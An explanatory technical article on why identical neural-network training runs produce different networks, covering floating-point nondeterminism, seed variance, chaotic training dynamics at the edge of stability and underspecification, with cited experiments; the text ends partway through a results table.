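# Why identical training runs produce different neural networks: chaotic dynamics or underspecification

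## What differs between two training runs of the same network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function give good answers on a set of examples. Training the same network twice on the same examples, with the same settings, normally produces two different sets of weights. The two networks will also give different answers to some inputs, even when their overall scores are nearly equal.

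Researchers have two explanations for why training the same network twice gives different results. One is that training amplifies tiny differences between the runs, as the weather amplifies small disturbances. The other is that many networks fit the training examples equally well, so something arbitrary determines which one a run produces.

### The update rule

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a label such as "cat". For each training image a loss function turns the gap between the network's answer and the correct label into one number, which is larger the worse the answer. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the slopes over all the examples at once would be slow,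 so practitioners use a batch, often a few hundred examples, and take a new batch for the next step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L_{B_t}(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the current batch, $L_{B_t}$ for the average loss on that batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. If a weight is 2.0, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is 3, and the learning rate is 0.1, then the weight's next value is 2.0 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7.

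Most software uses momentum, which means it steps along a decaying sum of past gradients. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* that Caffe multiplies each gradient by the learning rate before adding it to the sum, while PyTorch and TensorFlow multiply the finished sum. The two methods give different updates when the learning rate changes during training, which it usually does.

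An epoch is one pass through the training examples, and a run is one complete training, from the starting weights to the final weights. The update rule is deterministic, so two runs with the same starting weights, the same loss function at every step and exact arithmetic would produce identical weights. In practice, runs can differ in their starting weights, in the loss function at each step and in their rounding errors.

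### Where the randomness enters

In 2020 Pham, Qian and colleagues, in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, separated the randomness that people put into training on purpose from the variation that hardware and software add as a by-product. The deliberate part has four common sources:

- The starting weights are random draws. If all of them were equal, similar units in the network would receive the same updates and learn the same thing.
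- The software shuffles the examples before each epoch, so the batches differ in content and order.
- Data augmentation alters each image at random, for instance by mirroring it or shifting it by two pixels, which adds variety to the training set.
- Dropout sets a random part of the network's internal values to zero at each step, which discourages the network from fitting the training examples too closely.

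All four draw on a pseudorandom number generator, which turns one starting number, the random seed, into a long sequence that looks random. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) treats the seed as one more setting of the training procedure, like the learning rate. Seed variance is the spread of results over runs that differ only in their seed.

Fixing the seed removes the deliberate randomness, but a second run with the same seed (a same-seed rerun) can still differ from the first because of rounding.

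### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation. A machine that keeps three digits can therefore get two different answers for 1230 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. Floating-point addition is thus not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the answer. This also happens on real machines, which keep more digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which a computer evaluates as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A short program in the same post adds eight numbers in shuffled orders and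 finds 102 different totals.

Training consists largely of long sums, which occur in every matrix multiplication and in averaging gradients over a batch. Graphics processors (GPUs) split these sums across many cores. If each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes (an atomic add), the order of addition depends on the order in which the cores finish. Runs can also differ because of autotuning, in which the software times several algorithms for the same operation and keeps the fastest, which can change from one run to the next. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, still lists both among the known causes.

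GPUs can repeat a calculation exactly. Thinking Machines ran one matrix multiplication a thousand times and got the same bits every time, and most modern GPU operations avoid atomic adds with little loss of speed. The one exception the company names in common language-model use is the backward pass of FlashAttention, a fast method for computing attention, a central operation in these models. The backward pass computes gradients, so this exception affects training but not ordinary use of a finished model.

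Running the same training code on different hardware can also change the result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that the multiplication routine used by standard libraries depends on the hardware, and nothing ensures that two kinds of GPU use the same one. The same seed also produces different random sequences on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*. Their team at the company Gensyn trained a language model of 1.6 billion weights whose every training step can be reproduced bit for bit on different hardware. To do this, they had to fix the order of the sums inside each GPU, the order of the data, and the order in which machines combined their gradients. Training ran about five times slower than an optimised PyTorch version. Making training repeatable on a single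 machine is much easier.

Pham and colleagues trained one image classifier 16 times on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with every seed fixed and on the same model of GPU. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% overall, and from 38.1% to 90.5% on the class "camel". The results show that rounding differences in the last digits, and differences in the order in which parallel processes delivered the data, could grow into differences that a user would notice. However, the figures are a poor guide to what a same-seed rerun would produce today, because the default settings of the 2020 software allowed several operations that did not repeat exactly.

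A training run that is bit-for-bit repeatable produces the same network every time, but it may be just as sensitive to small changes as it was before it was made repeatable. A new seed or one altered weight could still produce a different network.

### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure is the spread of accuracy over many runs, either as a standard deviation or as the gap between the best run and the worst. Accuracy can hide a good deal. Suppose two networks each label five images:

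| Image | Correct label | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | dog | **cat** | dog |
| 3 | cat | cat | cat |
| 4 | dog | dog | **cat** |
| 5 | dog | dog | dog |

Both networks get four of the five images right, so the gap in accuracy is zero. But they give different answers on images 2 and 4, or 40% of the inputs. This share is called their disagreement, though some researchers call it churn. Whenever two networks disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, which here is also 40%.

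A further distinction concerns what the accuracy is *of*. A test set is a finite sample, and a network may do well on it through luck with a few borderline images. Test-set variance is the variance over runs of accuracy on one finite test set. Distribution-wise variance is the variance over runs of true accuracy on the whole distribution from which the test set was drawn. Nobody can test a network on a whole distribution, but Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, derived an unbiased estimate of the second quantity from test-set results:

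$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_i)\right)$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of test examples, $\mathrm{err}_S$ is a run's error rate on the test set, and $\mathrm{err}_i$ is 1 if the run gets example $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. All variances are over runs. The subtracted term is the variance that would arise if a run's mistakes on different examples were independent, with each example having its own error probability. The remainder reflects mistakes on different examples that tend to occur in the same runs, as they would if some runs produced truly better networks than others.

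Jordan applied the estimate to 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The standard deviation of test-set accuracy was 0.149 percentage points, and independent coin flips would have given 0.145. Subtracting the coin-flip variance from the test-set variance leaves a distribution-wise standard deviation of 0.033 points, which as a variance is about a twentieth of the test-set figure. So these networks were almost equally good, although they made their mistakes on different images. A claim that "training is noisy" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which measure it refers to.

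### Lucky seeds and slow runs

Practitioners began studying this subject because a new method may beat an old one by less than the difference between two seeds. To measure that difference, Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, at 30 seconds a run. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range from 89.01% to 90.83%. Longer training on 500 seeds raised the average to 90.70%, with a range from 90.14% to 91.41%. Accuracy had stopped rising by epoch 25 and the spread stayed constant after that, so more training of the same kind was unlikely to eliminate the differences between seeds. On ImageNet, a far larger image collection, he fine-tuned three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each and found gaps of about 0.4 to 0.5 points. All the runs of a given network started from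 the same pretrained weights except in the last layer, so this experiment probably understates the effect of a seed.

These numbers are large for CIFAR-10, where, as Jordan notes, less than one point separated the two best methods for most of the benchmark's history. The range between extremes exaggerates the variation, since it widens as one tries more seeds, and most of Picard's runs lay close to the average. His conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others also needs correcting, because choosing a lucky seed mostly means choosing a network that happens to suit one particular test set. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set in half and picked the quarter of fully trained runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. Bethard examined 85 papers on language processing and found that more than half used seeds in risky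 ways, such as fixing a single seed and reporting its result.

Identical runs also differ in how long they take to train. MLPerf is an industry benchmark that measures how long a computer system needs to train a network to a set quality. Mattson and colleagues reported that in its first round, runs with identical settings needed different numbers of epochs to reach the target. For MiniGo, a program that learns the game of Go, the number varied considerably even with a fixed seed. MiniGo generates its own training games, so a small difference between runs also changes the data. The organisers therefore required five runs for each vision task and ten for every other task, discarded the fastest and the slowest, and averaged the rest. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the benchmark's results page, still prescribes averaging over repeated runs and puts the remaining uncertainty in training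 time at very roughly 2.5% for imaging tasks and 5% for others.

### Two explanations and one question

The first explanation is that the dynamics of training amplify small differences between runs. Each update depends on the current weights, so a small difference in the weights at one step changes the gradient at the next. If these changes tend to widen the gap, it can grow exponentially until the two runs have little in common. Mathematicians call a system chaotic when small differences between starting points grow exponentially on average while the motion stays bounded. The best-known evidence is Summers and Dinneen's 2021 finding that changing one bit of the starting weights produces as much disagreement between runs as changing the seed. On this view, it hardly matters which source of randomness introduces the first difference, because training would amplify any of them.

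The second explanation is that the training data do not determine a single network. A network has so many weights that many settings of them, together called the solution set, fit the training examples equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally good held-out scores in the training domain but different behaviour elsewhere. On this account, the starting weights and the order of the batches select one member of the solution set, and chaotic dynamics are not needed to explain the differences between runs. One of Jordan's experiments supports this explanation by contrast. He repeatedly trained a regularised linear model, whose loss has a single lowest point, on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of less than 0.01 points.

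That linear model also shows why we need to explain both what makes two runs diverge and what allows them to end at different solutions. Its runs take their batches in different orders and follow different paths, but reach practically the same solution. Some difference in seed or rounding will separate almost any two runs for a while. The training dynamics determine whether that gap then grows or closes, but the runs can only finish at different solutions if the solution set contains more than one.

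## The case that training amplifies small differences

When two runs use the same batches in the same order but start from slightly different weights, how far apart they finish depends on how each training step changes the gap between them. The chaos explanation rests on a short calculation of that effect, and on experiments in which researchers made the smallest change they could and trained the network again.

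### How one step changes the gap

Write $w_t$ for the weights of one run and $w_t + \delta_t$ for the weights of the other, so that $\delta_t$ is the gap. Both runs follow the same update rule, and subtracting one update from the other gives

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta\,\big[\nabla L(w_t+\delta_t) - \nabla L(w_t)\big]$$

While the gap is small, the difference between the two gradients is very nearly $H_t\delta_t$. Here $H_t$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, which records how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. Substituting it gives

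$$\delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Momentum adds terms from earlier steps, but the Hessian still governs the result.

The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it simply multiplies by a number. That number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$, is the curvature of the loss in that direction. It is positive across a valley and negative across a ridge. One step multiplies the part of the gap that lies along such a direction by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.1, for which $2/\eta$ is 20, three curvatures give three different outcomes:

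| Curvature | Shape of the loss | Multiplier | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | gentle valley | 0.5 | halves |
| −1 | ridge | 1.1 | grows by 10% |
| 25 | steep valley | −1.5 | changes sides and grows by 50% |

The gap between two runs therefore grows along any direction where the curvature is negative or larger than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. On a ridge, two runs on either side of the crest move apart. In a valley that is too steep for the learning rate, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further from it than it started. Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, prove this condition for training without momentum and call such directions locally chaotic.

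### From one step to a whole run

Over a whole run the multipliers compound. After $T$ steps the gap is the product of all the step matrices applied to the initial gap, and the Lyapunov exponent is the average rate of growth per step:

$$\delta_T = (I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_0)\,\delta_0, \qquad \Lambda = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{\|\delta_T\|}{\|\delta_0\|}$$

A positive exponent means that tiny gaps grow exponentially on average, as they do in a chaotic system. The exponent can be negative even if gaps grow at some steps. If the curvature in the example above alternated between −1 and 5, the gap would grow by 10% and then halve, so every two steps would multiply it by 0.55. The directions of the Hessian also turn as the weights move, so a gap that lies along a growing direction at one step may lie along a shrinking one at the next.

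Real training stops after a finite number of steps, and two networks can't start infinitely close together, so researchers estimate a finite-time exponent from the early part of the separation. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) explains that the gap stops growing once it reaches the size of the region in which the weights move.

Exponential growth makes the size of the first difference almost irrelevant. Suppose that two runs differ by $5\times10^{-10}$ in one weight, about the smallest change that a 32-bit number allows there, and that the gap grows by 1% per step. It reaches order one after

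$$\frac{\ln(2\times10^{9})}{\ln 1.01} \approx \frac{21.4}{0.00995} \approx 2{,}150 \text{ steps}$$

With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in batches of 512, that is about 22 epochs. A difference a million times smaller would need only about 1,390 more steps. A run of 500 epochs has about 49,000 steps, so either difference would have ample time to grow as large as the gap between two runs with different random seeds.

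### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training raises the curvature to $2/\eta$ by itself, so choosing a small learning rate may not keep the curvature safely below that limit. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient over all the training examples, and tracked the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature in any direction. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached $2/\eta$, then stayed there or just above for most of the remaining training.

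In one of their experiments, a small network was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the sharpness limit at 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, as calculated above. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked. It then began falling again, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered near the limit. On a loss surface with fixed curvature, the swings would have kept growing without end. Lowering the learning rate, which raises the limit, made the sharpness start climbing again immediately.

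Avoiding this regime would make training very slow. Cohen and colleagues calculated that one standard image classifier on CIFAR-10 would need at least 16,622 steps at a learning rate small enough to stay below the limit throughout. The same network finished training in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16. They saw the same pattern in many other networks, including a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models), and with momentum, which moves the limit but does not remove it.

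At the limit, the multiplier is −1, so a gap along the sharpest direction neither grows nor shrinks. Slightly above the limit, the gap grows. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reports several curvatures 5% to 14% above $2/\eta$ in a small transformer that trained without diverging. For plain gradient descent, those values correspond to growth of 10% to 28% per step. But the sharpest directions in that network changed places from step to step, so no gap could keep growing at that rate for long. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behaviour and explains why training on it ends with the sharpness just below $2/\eta$, where gaps slowly shrink. Training at the edge of stability therefore stays close to the point where small differences start to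 grow, but they won't necessarily grow over the whole run.

It also strictly applies only to full-batch training, which hardly anyone uses. Cohen and colleagues report that with minibatches, the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, and that large learning rates and small batches lower it. If the sharpness stays below the limit, only negative curvature can make a gap between two runs grow.

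Herrmann and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to compute the whole Hessian at every step. When they trained these networks with ordinary batches on small images of digits and clothing, almost no curvatures exceeded $2/\eta$ for most of training, and nearly all the locally chaotic directions were ridges. Removing the ridge directions from every update left the networks stuck at much lower accuracy, whereas removing the valley directions did little harm. The researchers concluded that training needs local chaos. This may be too strong, because the removed part of each update also contained some of the movement that lowers the loss, and the experiment can't separate the effect of removing that movement from the effect of removing amplification.

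### Watching the gap grow

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, directly measured how quickly nearly identical networks separate during training. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, again using full batches so that nothing random happened after the start. For each set of starting weights, they made several copies with every weight shifted by at most $10^{-8}$, then tracked each copy's distance from the original. At a learning rate of 10, this distance grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The growth exponent, averaged over 50 starting points, was about 0.68, so the distance nearly doubled at each step of the exponential growth.

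The result depends heavily on the learning rate. None of the starting points showed exponential growth at small learning rates, but almost all did as the rate rose from about 1 to 10. These rates are unusually large, although training reached 90% accuracy fastest at about 7.5, close to where nearly every starting point had become sensitive. The team found similar behaviour in deeper networks and on CIFAR-10, but did not test ordinary batches or learning-rate schedules, both of which nearly all practical training uses.

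One simple example has a single weight and the loss $\tfrac14 w^4 - \tfrac12 w^2$, which has two lowest points, at −1 and 1. With a small learning rate, the weight settles at one of them. The curvature at both points is 2, so the weight can't settle at either when the learning rate is above 1. It then jumps between a few values, and at still larger learning rates it moves chaotically, even though there is only one weight and no randomness in the training.

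### One source of randomness at a time

The evidence from ordinary training is less direct because it comes from comparing finished networks. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the differences between runs by varying one source at a time. To test the starting weights, for example, they fixed the seeds for shuffling and data augmentation, switched the GPU software library cuDNN to its repeatable mode, and trained 100 networks, each with a different seed for the starting weights. cuDNN's rounding has no seed, so they tested it by fixing everything else and running the library in its faster, non-repeatable mode.

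The network was a 14-layer ResNet, a common design for image classifiers. It trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs and reached about 90% accuracy. The disagreement figures are averages over pairs of networks.

| What varied between the 100 runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
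| cuDNN rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the four sources contributed independently, their variances would add, and varying all four together would give a standard deviation of about 0.47 points. The measured value was 0.26, hardly more than any source gave alone. Rounding errors in a GPU library caused about as much variation as redrawing all the starting weights.

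Summers and Dinneen tested how small a disturbance could be and still have this effect by changing one randomly chosen weight in the network's first layer by the smallest amount its number format allowed, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In the first pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both networks were about 90% accurate by the end of training. They repeated the experiment 100 times with a different weight each time, and the last row of the table shows the results.

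The early gap in accuracy opened much faster than growth of 1% per step would allow. For a difference of $5\times10^{-10}$ to reach order one within three epochs, or about 290 steps, it would have to grow by more than 7% per step. This estimate is rough, since accuracy can change before the weights are far apart, but that rate is well within the range the curvature calculation allows.

The same test on other networks gave a less uniform picture:

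| Network and data | Disagreement, all sources varied | Disagreement, one bit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| One hidden layer (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 12.7% | 6.4% |
| One hidden layer (fully connected), CIFAR-10 | 24.9% | 23.4% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.56% | 0.30% |
| 18-layer ResNet, ImageNet | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Small recurrent language model, newspaper text | 17.4% | 17.7% |

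The linear model is the most useful comparison because, with a suitable learning rate, it doesn't amplify small differences. Its loss has no ridges, and a one-bit change stayed tiny throughout training and altered none of the final answers. The sources of randomness also had unequal effects, with new starting weights alone producing 0.5% disagreement and all the sources together producing 5.5%.

In the MNIST network and the shallow convolutional network, changing one bit produced only about half of the full disagreement. Summers and Dinneen suspect that the size of the effect depends on the network's architecture, its capacity and how closely it fits its training examples. The claim that any disturbance produces the full variation therefore holds for most of the deeper networks they tried, but not for every network.

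They also tested whether only the beginning of training is sensitive, by training networks identically for a number of epochs before letting a seed vary. Even after 50 identical epochs, the final spread of accuracy was nearly as large as usual, and it shrank only gradually as they moved the start of the randomness later. *The Butterfly Effect*, by Altintas, Kwok and Rolnick, describes a chaotic phase at the beginning of training, which would fit a sharper drop in the spread. The two findings are compatible if late differences grow more slowly but still have hundreds of epochs to add up.

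### A nudge of one part in a thousand

Jordan repeated the experiment with his own CIFAR-10 setup. He trained pairs of networks with the same seeds, but multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 in one network of each pair. A deliberate change like this to the weights, with everything else held fixed, is called a nudge. In runs of 128 epochs, the nudged networks disagreed with their partners on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for pairs with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch or the numerical precision of the first step had a similar effect. The two networks disagreed less when he applied the nudge later in training.

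The results depended on training length. In short runs, a nudge led to disagreement on fewer images (7.0% to 7.5%) than new seeds did (about 8.5%). Similarly, after one epoch, varying just one of the three controlled sources of randomness (starting weights, data order and augmentation) gave 25% to 40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.158 points with new starting weights alone and 0.160 with all three sources varied, a difference that was not statistically significant even with 4,000 runs of each kind.

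Amplification would produce this pattern. Two runs with different seeds start far apart, whereas a nudged pair starts almost together and needs time to separate. Once both pairs reach their maximum separation, the size of the initial gap no longer matters. But short runs may also differ because a briefly trained network still carries traces of its starting weights.

This dependence on training conditions may explain why earlier researchers disagreed about which source of variation matters most. Jordan reports that Fort and colleagues (2019) found that data order mattered less than starting weights when the learning rate was below its best value. Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that fixing the starting weights reduced disagreement and fixing the data order did not, while Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that data order mattered more than starting weights. If training had not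 yet amplified every difference as far as it could, one source could matter more than another, and which one mattered more could vary between setups. Nobody has shown that this explains all three results.

### Why the source drops out of the explanation

If new starting weights, a new data order, rounding errors and one altered bit all lead to the same amount of disagreement between runs, as in these experiments, then none of them can be the special cause of it. The explanation must lie in the training process, which the runs share. The linear model supports this argument because its training was subject to the same disturbances but did not amplify the smallest one.

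If training amplifies small differences, fixing the starting weights but letting the data order vary will usually not reduce the variation between runs. By the same reasoning, reruns of a language model with the same seed should diverge unless its calculations repeat exactly. The methods that Summers and Dinneen found to reduce the variation average several predictions and do not make training itself more stable.

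However, the experiments on ordinary training mostly compare finished networks. Their equal disagreement shows that the initial differences grew as far as they could, but not how fast. Growth slower than exponential, such as by a power of the number of steps, could lead to the same result in a long enough run. Herrmann and colleagues found that exponential separation gave way to slower growth as training converged. So there is strong evidence for extreme sensitivity in many standard networks, but weaker evidence for chaos in the mathematical sense.

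### The comparison with the weather

The standard comparison for this sensitivity is the weather, and it goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) studied equations for a fluid that gains energy from outside and loses it through friction. He found that solutions that stay within bounds and never repeat are ordinarily unstable, so slightly different starting states can develop into considerably different ones. Because weather observations always contain errors, he concluded that precise forecasts for the very distant future are impossible. Lorenz didn't call this chaos; the name came later (Science News, *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*).

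A chaotic system can have stable averages over many trajectories even when no single trajectory can be predicted far ahead. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in a given town on a given day three years from now, but records of past years give a good idea of how often it rains there in that month.

With neural networks, it is also practically impossible to tell before a run which images the network will get wrong, yet the share of runs that fail on each image can be measured precisely, and the networks' true accuracy hardly changes from run to run. Of Jordan's 60,000 fully trained networks, 36.2% correctly labeled one image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and 60.7% correctly labeled another. Both images were labeled correctly by 21.83% of the networks, close to the 21.97% expected if the two outcomes were independent.

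The comparison therefore justifies treating a single run as one draw from a distribution, much as forecasters treat a single weather simulation. To learn what a training method does, researchers should look at the spread over many runs.

When training amplifies small differences, the accuracy of the resulting networks may be stable across runs or may vary widely, so one has to measure it. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a pretrained language model, 1,000 times each on a small set of sentence pairs. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, so some of the larger model's runs produced much better networks than others.

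Unlike the weather, a training run also usually slows down as its learning rate falls, and it ends at one set of weights without visiting the others it might have reached. The atmosphere never comes to rest, and a long enough record of it includes most kinds of weather. The rule that updates the weights also changes during training because, as Farid notes, the batches and the learning rate change. Results about the long-run behaviour of systems with fixed equations therefore don't automatically apply to training.

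Amplification does not predict how much two finished networks will disagree. On CIFAR-10, changing one bit led to 19.8% disagreement in a 6-layer ResNet and 4.7% in an 18-layer one. In both cases, this was almost as much as all sources of randomness produced together. Training had amplified the change about as far as it would go in each network, but the limit was about four times higher in the 6-layer network. Amplification explains how runs reach the limit, but something else about the network and its data must determine what the limit is.

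## The case that the data leave the solution open

According to the underspecification explanation, two finished networks can disagree on an input only as much as good fits to the training data differ there. Runs agree when every good fit gives the same answer for that input, and their answers vary when good fits give different ones.

### What underspecification means

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a pipeline as underspecified if it can return many predictors that have equally good held-out scores in the training domain but behave differently elsewhere. A predictor is any finished model, and a held-out score is measured on examples of the same kind as the training data that were not used for training. The 2022 journal version defines the pipeline as the whole procedure for training and validating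 a predictor. Validation belongs in the definition because a stricter final test would rule out some predictors even if the data and the network stayed the same.

One way to write the idea is as a set:

$$\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon = \{\,f : R(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon\,\}$$

Here $R(f)$ is the error of predictor $f$ in the training domain, $R_{\min}$ is the lowest error the pipeline can reach, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in error treated as negligible in validation. The pipeline is underspecified if it can return many members of this set. These members must differ in their answers, not just their weights, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the answers.

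Unlike overfitting, underspecification cannot be detected by an ordinary test on held-out examples. An overfitted network does well on its training examples but badly on that test, while the predictors from an underspecified pipeline all pass it. To tell these predictors apart, researchers need a stress test, which evaluates them on inputs or properties that the ordinary test does not cover.

Underspecification also differs from failure caused by a known shift in the data. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and grass is the best available clue to the label "cow", then training rewards every run for using the grass, and every run fails on a cow on a beach. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because accuracy in the training domain conflicts with the behaviour people want. If the animal's shape is as good a clue as the grass, a network that uses shape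 would score just as well. The pipeline could return that network but does not favour it, so some runs may handle the beach and others may not. Repeated runs can therefore help to diagnose a failure, because a structural failure lowers all the scores on the shifted data together, while underspecification spreads them out. The two can also occur together.

D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification more informally as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and the ones their pipeline enforces. If the pipeline enforces only accuracy on held-out data, any other property of the network may depend on arbitrary details. They list the starting seed, the order of the data and the hardware among these details.

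Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, so a statistician can't tell from the fit alone which account of the data to believe. *Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) traces this observation to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote about it in 2001 as the "Rashomon effect", named after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. D'Amour and colleagues extended it to how such models behave outside the training domain.

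### An epidemic with two unknowns

The simplest case in D'Amour and colleagues' paper involves no neural network. A standard model of an epidemic divides $N$ people into those who can still catch the disease ($S$), those who have it ($I$) and those who have recovered:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S I}{N} - \frac{I}{D}$$

The transmission rate $\beta$ measures how fast an infected person passes the disease on, and $D$ is the average length of an infection in days. In the first weeks almost everybody can still catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

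$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts reveal that difference but not the two numbers separately. The following pairs all produce early growth of 0.20 per day, and the last column gives the share of the population infected at the peak, which the full equations put at $1 - (1+\ln \beta D)/(\beta D)$:

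| $\beta$ | $D$ (days) | Early growth per day | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5 | 0.20 | 15% |
| 0.30 | 10 | 0.20 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.20 | 48% |

No test on held-out counts from the same weeks would distinguish these three models, yet their peak forecasts differ by a factor of three. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the pair of values they got depended on the starting point.

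Larger early counts would determine the growth rate more precisely but leave the peak just as uncertain. A direct measurement of how long patients stay infected would determine $D$ and therefore the forecast. New information helps only if it bears on the open question, and more data of the same kind may not.

### Random features and interchangeable genes

The next case in the same paper is closer to a neural network. A random-features model is a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays at its random starting values, so that training adjusts only the second:

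$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \theta_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x)$$

The $w_j$ are the random weights and the $\theta_j$ are the weights that training fits. With more hidden units than training examples, infinitely many choices of $\theta$ fit the examples exactly. A common convention is to take the smallest, which gives exactly one solution for each draw of the $w_j$. The seed affects the result only through that draw, so the path of training can't amplify small differences between runs.

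D'Amour and colleagues analysed what happens when the numbers of inputs, examples and hidden units are all large. In the training domain, two networks with different random weights have practically the same error. They then shifted the average of the inputs in a direction chosen to increase one network's error. That network's error rose much more than the error of a network with independently drawn weights. The two networks' errors point in different directions, which the ordinary test doesn't detect because it measures only the average size of the errors.

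This proves that networks with equal scores can have different weaknesses, even when the model is simple enough to analyse completely. It is weaker evidence of how large the differences will be in practice, because real changes in the data are not designed to make one network perform worse.

The paper's third simple case comes from medical genetics. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so within one population a whole cluster of genetic variants can carry nearly the same information. A predictor of disease risk needs only one variant from each cluster, and the choice is arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors from different choices. Their performance was similar in the training population but varied more in people of other ancestry, where the variants in a cluster are correlated differently. The predictors were linear, so chaotic training can't explain why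 they differed.

### Networks that differ in their seed

For practical systems, the researchers trained the same pipeline repeatedly, made changes that had no practical effect on the ordinary score, and ran stress tests on the resulting networks. D'Amour and Heller explain that the change was mainly the random seed. The numbers of runs varied considerably:

| Task | Networks | Ordinary test | Stress test |
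|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs (ResNet-50) | 50 | practically equal accuracy | on some kinds of corrupted image, accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more |
| The same task, with larger pretrained networks (BiT) | 30 | practically equal accuracy | a similar pattern |
| Detecting eye disease in retinal photographs | 10 | little variation | wider variation on a type of camera absent from training |
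| Recognising skin conditions | 10 | stable overall accuracy | accuracy on particular skin types varied with the seed |
| Language tasks with BERT | 100 | similar scores | reliance on links between gender and occupation varied |
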